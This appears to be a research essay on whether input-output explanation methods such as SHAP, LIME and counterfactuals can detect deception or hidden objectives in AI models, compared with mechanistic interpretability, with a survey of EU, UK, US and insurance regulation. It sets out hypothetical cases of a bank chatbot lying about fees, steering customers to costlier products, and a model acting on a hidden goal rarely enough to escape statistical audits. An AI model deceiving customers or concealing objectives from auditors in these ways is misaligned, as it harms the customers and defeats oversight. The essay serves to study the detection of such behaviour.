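# Can model-agnostic explanations reveal deception in AI models, and do rules that favour them hold back mechanistic interpretability?

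## Two ways to explain an AI model, and what counts as deception

Explainability, in artificial intelligence, means giving people an account of why an AI model produces its outputs. Modern models need explaining because nobody writes the rules they follow. Developers choose the data and design a training process, which sets the model's internal numbers, often billions of them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms a network has learned, and almost never do.

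People want such an account for different purposes. In some jurisdictions, a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant reasons. A safety auditor may want to know whether a capable language model is pursuing a goal that it keeps out of its answers. The word "explainability" covers both, but a tool that can explain a loan refusal may not reveal a hidden goal. The usual tools for explaining loan decisions use only a model's inputs and outputs. Many safety researchers hope to detect hidden goals through mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computation in between.

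This raises two questions. The first is what each kind of explanation can certify. To certify a property is to give evidence strong enough to rule it in or out with a stated degree of confidence. The second is whether financial and data-protection regulators, if they ask for the kind of explanation that suits a refused loan, draw money and attention away from inspecting models' internals or leave that work unaffected.

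### Explanations from inputs and outputs

A model-agnostic explanation is one that an analyst can compute for any kind of model, because it uses only inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the term as treating the original model as a black box. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time:

1. Split the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
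2. Make many variants of the input (say 5,000) by switching off parts at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its outputs.
4. Weight the variants so that those closest to the original count most.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum over a handful of parts. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation.

LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). Here *f* is the model under study, *L* is the mismatch between *f* and *g* on nearby variants of the input, weighted by *π*, and *Ω* penalises complexity.

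This can reveal problems that accuracy scores miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out examples. LIME showed that some of its predictions relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that the fitted sum describes the model only near one input, and that some behaviour does not break down into the chosen parts. For example, no list of image patches will explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

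SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the input features (income, age, existing debt) and the payoff is the prediction. The score of feature *j* is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq [d]\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\bigr]$$

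There are *d* features, and *J* runs over every set of features that leaves out *j*. *v*(*J*) is the model's average output when the features in *J* keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. If the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, the score of income is the change in the average prediction when income is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *J* come before *j*.

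The scores always add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that, once the analyst has decided how to treat missing features, Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy this and two other reasonable conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets zero, and the second is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if the analyst chooses the right weights.

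The uniqueness result does not fully determine the explanation, because analysts still have to choose *v*. A widely used version fills in the unrevealed features with values from the whole population, regardless of the revealed ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls this version interventional. It can create applicants who could not exist, and the model's output on them is still included in the average.

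Instead of scores, counterfactual explanations give a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the bank tells a refused applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. A program finds such a statement by searching for the input closest to the real one that gets the desired output. Wachter and colleagues measure closeness by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This favours answers that change only a few features.

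They tried it on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For each student they searched for the nearest change that would bring the predicted grade to average. The changes they found included switching Black students' race to white, but never switching a white student's race. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the prediction for that person depended on race, but one that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the dependencies. An auditor looking for a hidden goal mostly needs evidence that something is absent, which such a counterfactual doesn't provide.

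### Explanations from the computation inside

Sharkey and colleagues sort these methods by the question that motivated them. SHAP and LIME came from asking why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability came from asking how a network solves a whole class of problems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a mechanistic analysis to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them.

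The raw material is activations. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ with every input. The obvious first step is to look at single positions in the list, called neurons, and see what makes each one large. The standard view, though not a settled one, is that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for *features*. In this field a feature is a pattern across many neurons, often a direction in the space of activations, that corresponds to a concept. (In the SHAP literature "feature" just means an input such as income, which causes endless confusion.)

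A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such patterns without naming them in advance. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. One half, the encoder, turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z*; the other half, the decoder, rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\mathrm{Decoder}(z)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of *z* to zero. With only a few entries active at a time, each one has a fair chance of standing for something specific. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and give it a label, or get a language model to do so. The labels are guesses, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may play no causal role.

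Probes, by contrast, start with a concept the examiner already has in mind. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. The auditor can query the chatbot and find no pandering in its answers. If a classifier also cannot tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot does not pander, because a model can hardly adjust to information it does not represent. I would give this evidence less weight than the example suggests, because the activations might contain the information in a form the classifier cannot detect.

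A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the model's internals. They delete a component's contribution (ablation), swap in the activations from a different input (patching), or add a direction to the activations (steering), and then check whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. One group found a single direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. This is good causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, but as Barez and colleagues point out, it does not show that refusal in that model depends on that direction alone.

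A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of some of its components or features and the connections that carry information between them. In the best-known case, two components called attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, together let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Researchers check a proposed circuit by testing whether it reproduces the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most current methods trace how a model produced a single token, roughly a word or part of a word, so a deception that unfolds over a long conversation is much harder to trace.

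Barez and colleagues think mechanistic methods are most needed for finding intents that outputs do not reveal and for verifying that a model lacks a capability. They also say it is largely untested whether understanding a model helps make it safer, though much of the field assumes it does.

### Access, method and duty

Debates about explainability regularly run together what an examiner may look at, what the examiner computes, and what the law demands.

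Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access to an AI model. With black-box access, an examiner can only send queries and see outputs. White-box access lets the examiner inspect weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. It argues, reasonably, that queries give concrete evidence about the actual system and work whatever is inside it.

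Whether a method has black-box or white-box access to a model is a separate question from whether its explanation is model-agnostic or mechanistic, as gradient attribution shows. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced a method based on it called integrated gradients. The analyst picks a neutral baseline input, averages the gradient along a straight line from there to the real input, and multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its real and baseline values. The result is a list of scores in the same form as SHAP's, although the numbers can differ. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a real input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley averaging splits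 it equally.

In practice the analyst needs white-box access to get the gradients, but the scores depend only on the network's input-output function (the complete mapping from every possible input to the model's output). They contain no information about how the network computes that output. Sundararajan and colleagues made this a requirement called implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output on every input must receive the same attributions, however differently they are built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as meeting the same requirement. DeepLIFT, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, fails it.

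| Method | Access needed to run it | Can two models with identical outputs get different explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Queries | No, apart from sampling noise |
| Counterfactual search | Queries; gradients make it faster | No, apart from where the search happens to stop |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | No |
| DeepLIFT | Weights and activations | Yes |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits | Activations, and a way to intervene on them | Yes |

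A "no" in the last column is an advantage for explaining a loan decision, because the reasons given to the applicant should not depend on an engineer's choice of architecture. It is a serious limitation for finding a hidden goal. A "yes" does not guarantee that a method reveals the model's mechanism. DeepLIFT's scores, for example, vary with the implementation because of how it approximates gradients.

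The labels can also mislead. "SHAP" covers both Kernel SHAP, which needs only queries to the model, and Deep SHAP, which uses the network's structure to run faster. Wachter and colleagues ran their searches with a gradient-based optimiser, although their paper's title includes the phrase "without opening the black box".

A legal duty to give customers reasons for a decision does not settle what an auditor may see. Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that none of these aims requires disclosing the system's internal logic. One can accept this and still think that a supervisor should be able to inspect the weights. Casper and colleagues observe that calls for audits often don't specify what access auditors should have.

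### False outputs, lies and deception

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that an account has no fee when it does. The customer can't tell from that sentence whether the chatbot is mistaken or lying. The model may have learned from an old price list, in which case the false output is what people call a hallucination, and better data would fix it. Or the model may represent the correct fee internally and still say there is none. That would be a lie, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes as a model stating something that it believes to be false.

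A model can make false statements without deceiving anyone, as when it writes a villain's speech on request. It can also deceive while saying only true things. For example, a chatbot might mislead customers by leaving out the cheaper account whenever the omission helps sell the more expensive one. Deception is causing a false belief in someone *because* the false belief serves the deceiver's goal. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model denies or does not disclose. Deception and hidden objectives often occur together, but a model could have a hidden objective for a long time before anyone asked a question that it had to evade.

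The people who run a model can also deceive. A credit-scoring model with a dozen inputs makes no assertions to anyone, but the bank that runs it can still deceive people by rigging the model so that its explanations look harmless.

Researchers disagree about what it takes to establish the "because" in this definition. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) try to define deception without referring to intentions. On their functional definition, a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to form a false belief and act reasonably on it, and the action benefits the sender. To separate deception from errors that happen to help the sender, they look at whether the signal becomes more likely when the sender gains from it, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver does. An examiner could test all of this from outside the model. But their formal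 definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's belief, so it still relies on a mental state of the sender.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition of intention that refers only to behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it would be content to act differently were that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, a player who may be weak or strong always defends, so that the opponent will believe the player is strong and not attack. If the opponent is guaranteed never to attack, the player switches to the honest policy of retreating when weak, so the bluff was intended to prevent the attack. The test is appealing, but it is much easier to run in a small game than on a language model in the real world.

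*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* is more pessimistic. It defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome, and argues that distinguishing this from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Such claims are hard to establish for current language models, and there may be no fact that settles them.

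If deception is a matter of behaviour alone, the complete input-output function would settle whether a model deceives, but an outside examiner can query only a tiny part of it. If deception depends on what the model internally represents and aims at, two models could give the same output for every possible input while only one of them deceived, and no number of queries would tell them apart.

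## What regulators require and which methods they name

Binding law in the EU and the United States requires firms to explain certain automated decisions but does not prescribe a method. Supervisory guidance describes what supervisors hope to see and often creates no new obligations, but some of it names model-agnostic methods such as SHAP and LIME. Banks and insurers use these tools widely. The claim that regulators favour model-agnostic explanations is therefore partly right about guidance but wrong about legislation.

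### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people under Article 15(1)(h) to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These are the decisions covered by Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A credit agency must therefore provide this information even when the lender makes the final decision.

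That ruling left open how much information is enough. The CJEU answered that question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and declined to say more, citing trade secrets. According to the Austrian court that heard the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

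That court asked an expert what information the agency had to give CK. The expert's list included the mathematical formula behind the score, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had computed with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

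The CJEU held more narrowly that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this duty. A company also can't use its system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. The Court added that, for credit profiling like this, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

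That is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. A company can produce one by querying its model, so the CJEU has in effect accepted that a company may be able to meet a binding duty without examining the model's internals. However, the ruling concerns credit profiles, offers what-if statements as one possibility among others, and leaves the national court to decide whether they are sufficient. An explanation made of circuits and activations would closely resemble the step-by-step description that the Court rejected, unless someone translated it into ordinary reasons. The ruling does not stop a company from finding those reasons by studying the model's internals.

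The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be true, so even a clear, simple one fails if the system did something else. The CJEU therefore held that Dun & Bradstreet must account for any difference between the profile that led to CK being refused a contract and the result it had reported to her. CK could see that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. A court or data protection authority is better placed than the customer to detect a false explanation, because a company that invokes trade secrets must disclose the information to one of them, which then decides how much the customer may see.

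### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) describe these duties in layers. Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer, to write technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. Articles 13 and 14 require the provider to give deployers, the organisations that use the system, instructions on its capabilities and limits, how to interpret its outputs, and how people can oversee it.

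Under Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the person affected has a separate right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right extends to decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help, which the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not cover. But the AI system's role is easy to explain. A bank could say, for example, that the system's score decided which applications went to a loan officer, without using any explanation tool.

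None of these articles names a technique. Article 11 leaves the most room for mechanistic evidence, because the technical documentation it requires is for authorities and assessors, who don't need everything explained in plain words.

In July 2026 the EU also postponed much of this by amending the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the first three sections of Chapter III will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include credit scoring. Those sections contain Articles 11, 13 and 14.

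The postponement's effect on Article 86 is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which shows the law as amended, places the article in Chapter IX, among the remedies. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), in a consumer manual written before the amendment, gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, then, a refused applicant can already invoke it. A lender might reply that no system yet counts as high-risk, because the classification rules are in the postponed part of the Act. If the applicant's reading is right, deployers have owed explanations since August 2026, sixteen months before developers must supply the documentation that deployers would naturally rely on.

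### Guidance for insurers and banks

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for insurance supervision, gives the clearest official endorsement of SHAP and LIME. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises supervisors to require that insurers can "meaningfully explain the outcomes" of the AI systems they use. The paper suggests that insurers could deploy only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. It also suggests that the deployment of complex systems "could be conditional on" the use of tools such as Shapley values or LIME.

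The word "could" makes this a suggestion, not a requirement. IAIS presents the paper as an account of how its existing principles apply to AI, and *IAIS releases final version of its application paper on the supervision* (Asia Insurance Review, 2025) notes that the paper proposes no new standards. IAIS also tells insurers to consider and document the limitations of these tools, including for generative AI. Still, a compliance officer who wants to know what a supervisor would accept will find two methods named in the paper, both model-agnostic.

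In one of IAIS's example explanations, an insurer that uses SHAP in underwriting tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These percentages are easy to read but leave out much of what SHAP computes, including whether driving history raised or lowered the premium and by how much.

The suggested approach for a customer service chatbot is to show its confidence in an answer, such as 85%, and offer to connect the customer to a human agent. This may well catch honest mistakes, but it would not catch a chatbot that steers customers towards expensive policies, because that chatbot could show the same 85%.

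IAIS expects auditors and supervisors to receive more technical information than customers do. Its examples are how the insurer collected and processed the data, feature importance, and the reasoning behind technical choices. Feature importance scores a model's inputs, and none of the examples refers to weights or activations, though the list is only illustrative. For systems that combine text, images, video and audio, IAIS accepts that the desired level of explainability may not be achievable, and recommends guardrails, human oversight or a simpler model instead.

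In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cover banks as well as insurers. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own. They use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings arrived at it. They note that NIST, the US standards agency, uses the two words the other way round. On their account, an interpretable model is also explainable, but an explainable model need not be interpretable. For models too complex to interpret, they describe three techniques that firms can apply after training: SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations.

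They are candid about the weaknesses of such techniques and list five:

- An explanation may not faithfully represent the model's actual decision.
- Small changes to the input can lead to drastically different explanations.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population or dataset.
- No universally accepted metric exists for whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

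The last two problems are worse together, because a supervisor needs some way to check a plausible explanation that may be misleading, and there is no agreed test. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite research in which a black-box model could be manipulated to produce misleading explanations.

Still, they suggest that guidelines could require firms to use inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least "sufficiently informative explainability techniques" for black-box models. Since one technique may not be enough, supervisors might require several. This is sensible for a loan model, where methods with different weaknesses can expose each other's errors. But SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all draw on the same input-output function, so using all three adds no evidence about how the model computes its outputs.

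They would also let supervisors waive part of the explainability standard for a complex model if it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones and its explainability gap is limited. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, human oversight and circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme situations. This trade seems reasonable for ordinary model error but is a poor one if the worry is concealment, because a model with a hidden objective may perform very well on everything its owner measures.

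Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention mechanistic interpretability only in a box on large language models. They give the example of attribution graphs, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic used to partly trace the intermediate steps between a prompt and a response in one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also warn that the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. They do not suggest that supervisors ask banks for either kind of evidence.

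### What firms use, and why

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods among the UK financial firms that answered, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. This does not show that regulation caused firms to use them. Half of the respondents also said that they only partly understood the AI technologies they use, because they rely on third-party models. A bank that can only query a vendor's model can run Kernel SHAP but not a probe, regardless of what its supervisor prefers.

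Supervisors differ on how well a firm must understand a vendor's model. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. A bank that took the Emirati standard literally would find SHAP scores inadequate and would struggle to use any large language model.

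Canada's final rules for banks and insurers name no explainability technique. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI tells institutions to set explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, its level of autonomy, regulatory requirements and its potential impact on customers. Independent reviewers may then evaluate "the level of explainability for the model workings" in light of the intended use. "Model workings" could easily cover internals, but OSFI adds that the evaluation includes confirming that *outputs* are appropriately explainable, which a bank could read as permission to explain only outputs. In a letter about the guideline, OSFI reports that stakeholders had asked for more guidance on explainability and that it added some throughout, but it did not add a list of approved techniques.

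US banking regulators have recently moved towards asking for less. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other banking agencies in April 2026, mentions interpretability once. A bank may check whether a model is conceptually sound by evaluating its theoretical construction, but for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. The agencies do not name any interpretability measures. They also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

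The new guidance replaces texts that covered explainability in more detail. In *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the "Model Risk Management" booklet of its handbook for examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had used the booklet's 2021 edition as an example of explicit guidance on explainability. Where a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, that edition called for a judgement on whether the model was explainable enough for its use.

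A separate US rule, Regulation B, predates SHAP and LIME by decades. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and requires a lender that turns down an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary does not require any one method for selecting the reasons from a credit-scoring system. A lender can use SHAP to rank candidate reasons, or a much simpler comparison of the applicant's points with those of other applicants.

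### Scoring the tools against the AI Act

If a law names no method, a firm still has to choose one. To help with that choice, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten model-agnostic methods against the AI Act. They started with over 100 algorithms covered by 30 recent surveys of explainable AI and concentrated on those cited in at least ten surveys. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A legal expert among them read the Act and decided which properties each provision requires. Mandatory properties got a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5.

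Their ratings for SHAP and LIME were far apart:

| Property | SHAP | LIME | Weight under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that influenced the output | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Leaves out no feature that did | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Covers the model's full rationale | 3 | 2 | Not required |
| Stable under small changes to the input | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard to manipulate | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uses few features | 3 | 3 | 1 |
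| Level of detail | 3 | 2 | Not required |

The first three properties make up a category called faithfulness, the next two robustness, and the last two complexity. The compliance score of a method for a given provision is

$$S=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p\in R}\frac{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s x_s}{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s}$$

where *R* is the set of categories that the provision requires, *s* runs over the required properties in category *p*, *λ* is the legal weight, and *x* is the rating divided by five. A method gets no score if it answers the wrong kind of question, for example if it describes only the model's overall behaviour when the provision concerns a single decision.

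Under Article 86, SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity. Its average of 0.80 is the highest of the ten methods. LIME scores 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and its average of 0.40 is the lowest of the nine methods that qualify. SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76. LIME does not qualify for Article 11, because it explains single predictions and the documentation must describe the whole system.

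These scores are expert judgements, not experimental measurements. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a first draft of the ratings, then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. They say that a high score does not prove legal compliance, and the scores are meaningful only relative to those of the other methods in the set.

Sovrano and colleagues shifted the legal weights up or down by as much as 0.2 and found that the order of the methods stayed the same. The ratings themselves are more doubtful. If SHAP's two top marks for faithfulness fell from 5 to 3, its score under Article 86 would drop from 0.80 to 0.67, just below that of Anchors, a method that explains predictions with short if-then rules. A lower mark could be justified, because they award the 5s for exact Shapley values and note that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful.

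Sovrano and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. But SHAP earns its top marks for identifying which inputs contributed to the output, and the same inputs can contribute to the outputs of two models that reason quite differently. The study also compared model-agnostic methods only with each other, so it offers no evidence that the AI Act prefers them to mechanistic ones. It contains no argument against including an analysis of activations in a developer's Article 11 documentation.

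### What the duties are for

| Text | Legal force | Methods named | Purpose of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as the CJEU reads it | Binding | None, but a what-if statement may suffice | Lets a person respond to a decision and contest it |
| AI Act Articles 11, 13 and 14 | Binding, for credit scoring from December 2027 | None | Documentation, correct use and human oversight |
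| AI Act Article 86 | Binding, start date open to argument | None | Lets a person challenge a decision |
| IAIS paper | Guidance | Shapley values, LIME, decision trees | Fair treatment of customers, financial soundness of insurers |
| OSFI guideline | Supervisory guideline, from May 2027 | None | Keeps losses from flawed models in check |
| Federal Reserve guidance | Not enforceable | None | Checks that a model is sound |
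| US Regulation B | Binding | None | Tells applicants why a lender refused them |

The CJEU states that the main purpose of the GDPR's right to information about an automated decision is to enable people to express their point of view on the decision and to contest it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86 of the AI Act, similarly argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations under the Act must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. A good counterfactual may be more useful for that purpose than a complete account of the network. For example, someone who learns that the bank would have approved their loan if its records had not shown a missed payment knows which record to dispute.

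Financial supervisors mostly worry about mistakes. IAIS gives the example of an underwriting model that misprices some groups of customers, leaving the insurer with too little in premiums to pay future claims. For language models, it treats false statements as hallucinations and suggests that a person validate the output. That makes sense if the false statements are accidents, but a model that aimed to mislead would have a reason to produce falsehoods that the reviewer would miss.

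None of these duties is meant to find models that conceal their aims, though a few passages deal with a system's objectives. IAIS asks senior managers to be transparent about an AI system's objectives and, where it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), about how it balances short-term and long-term rewards. The AI Act similarly requires technical documentation to state what the developer designed the system to optimise for. Both concern the objective that people set, so these disclosures won't include one that the model hides.

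In its discussion of discrimination, IAIS warns that a neural network may combine address, job and shopping habits into a stand-in for ethnicity or gender without its programmers noticing. For certain high-risk uses, it wants insurers to regularly extract and document the relationships that a model has inferred. An audit for hidden objectives would also look for something that nobody meant the model to learn, but the outputs might contain much less evidence of it. A stand-in for ethnicity affects thousands of premiums, so an insurer can find it by comparing outcomes across groups, as IAIS recommends. A model that acted on a hidden objective only in rare circumstances could leave almost no statistical trace.

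The definitions of model risk are broad enough to include deception. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which would surely include a bank's losses from a model that pursued a goal other than the intended one. But the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these technologies are new and changing fast. (An agentic system carries out tasks on its own instead of only producing estimates or text.) These are the systems most likely to be capable of strategic deception. The OCC has said the agencies plan to request information on how banks use them. The guidance lets each bank's risk management decide which controls such systems need.

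## The philosophical dispute over functional and mechanistic explanation

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether describing a system's functions is enough to explain it, or whether an explanation must describe the mechanism. The argument looks relevant to AI because the word "functional" is ambiguous, which makes "functional explanation" sound like what SHAP and LIME provide.

The word "functional" can refer to a system's input-output function or to its functional organisation, meaning what its internal parts do and how they work together. Suppose two programs multiply whole numbers below 100. One adds the first number to itself repeatedly, and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. They have the same input-output function but different functional organisation. Similarly, suppose two bank chatbots happen to give the same answer to every possible question about fees.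 One reads the fee from the price list, and the other works out which answer will stop the customer from leaving. The bank would surely want to know which one it had, but it could not find out by asking them about fees.

Model-agnostic methods address only the input-output function, so they must explain both chatbots in the same way, as a formal proof confirms. A comparison with psychology does not justify these methods, because psychological explanations include claims about functional organisation and a list of SHAP scores does not. Psychologists can explain forgetting without mentioning neurons, which might suggest that explaining an AI model does not require its activations. But they explain it by a short-term memory store of limited capacity, which is an internal part with a function. That explanation could be wrong even if it predicted the result of every memory test.

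The two meanings are easy to confuse. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, quotes the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver, who characterise a black box's function by its inputs and outputs, "plus the algorithm, perhaps", and whether the algorithm is included matters greatly to an auditor.

### Are functional explanations unfinished mechanistic ones?

Robert Cummins gave the standard account of functional analysis in 1975. The analyst breaks down a capacity of a whole system into simpler capacities that produce the original when the system exercises them in the right order. For example, an assembly line's capacity to build cars breaks down into the workers' capacities to fit doors and tighten bolts. The function of a part is what it contributes to the capacity under analysis. Cummins also held that an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities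 are much less sophisticated than the original. By that standard, a "lying module" would explain very little about why a model lies until someone broke the module down further.

In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms that leave out some structural aspects. Filling in those aspects turns the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about the paper, Piccinini presents this as a challenge to the received view that functional analysis is distinct from and independent of mechanistic explanation. If Piccinini and Craver are right, a functional analysis is false when nothing in the system performs the functions it describes.

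Defenders of independent functional explanation reply that very different materials can support the same functional organisation, which philosophers call multiple realisability. For example, both neurons and silicon chips could implement a short-term memory store. An explanation that mentions only the store covers both cases, while a list of neurons misses what the two cases have in common. Daniel Weiskopf, a leading defender, holds that a psychological model can explain well even if its components don't line up with parts of the brain. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, another blog post, leaves open how much psychological and neural models can differ about the mind's causal structure, and what to do when they conflict.

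Other critics dispute particular steps in the argument. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver use considerations about what functional analyses should be to defend a claim about what they are. According to *revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*, the disagreement may ultimately be about the nature of tasks. If a system's task does not depend on its mechanism, functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation.

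This last point matters for hidden objectives. A bank that builds a credit model decides the task before training and can analyse the model with that task in mind. An auditor who suspects a language model of having a hidden objective is unsure what task the model is really performing. An analysis that takes the task as given will not reveal that the model has a different one.

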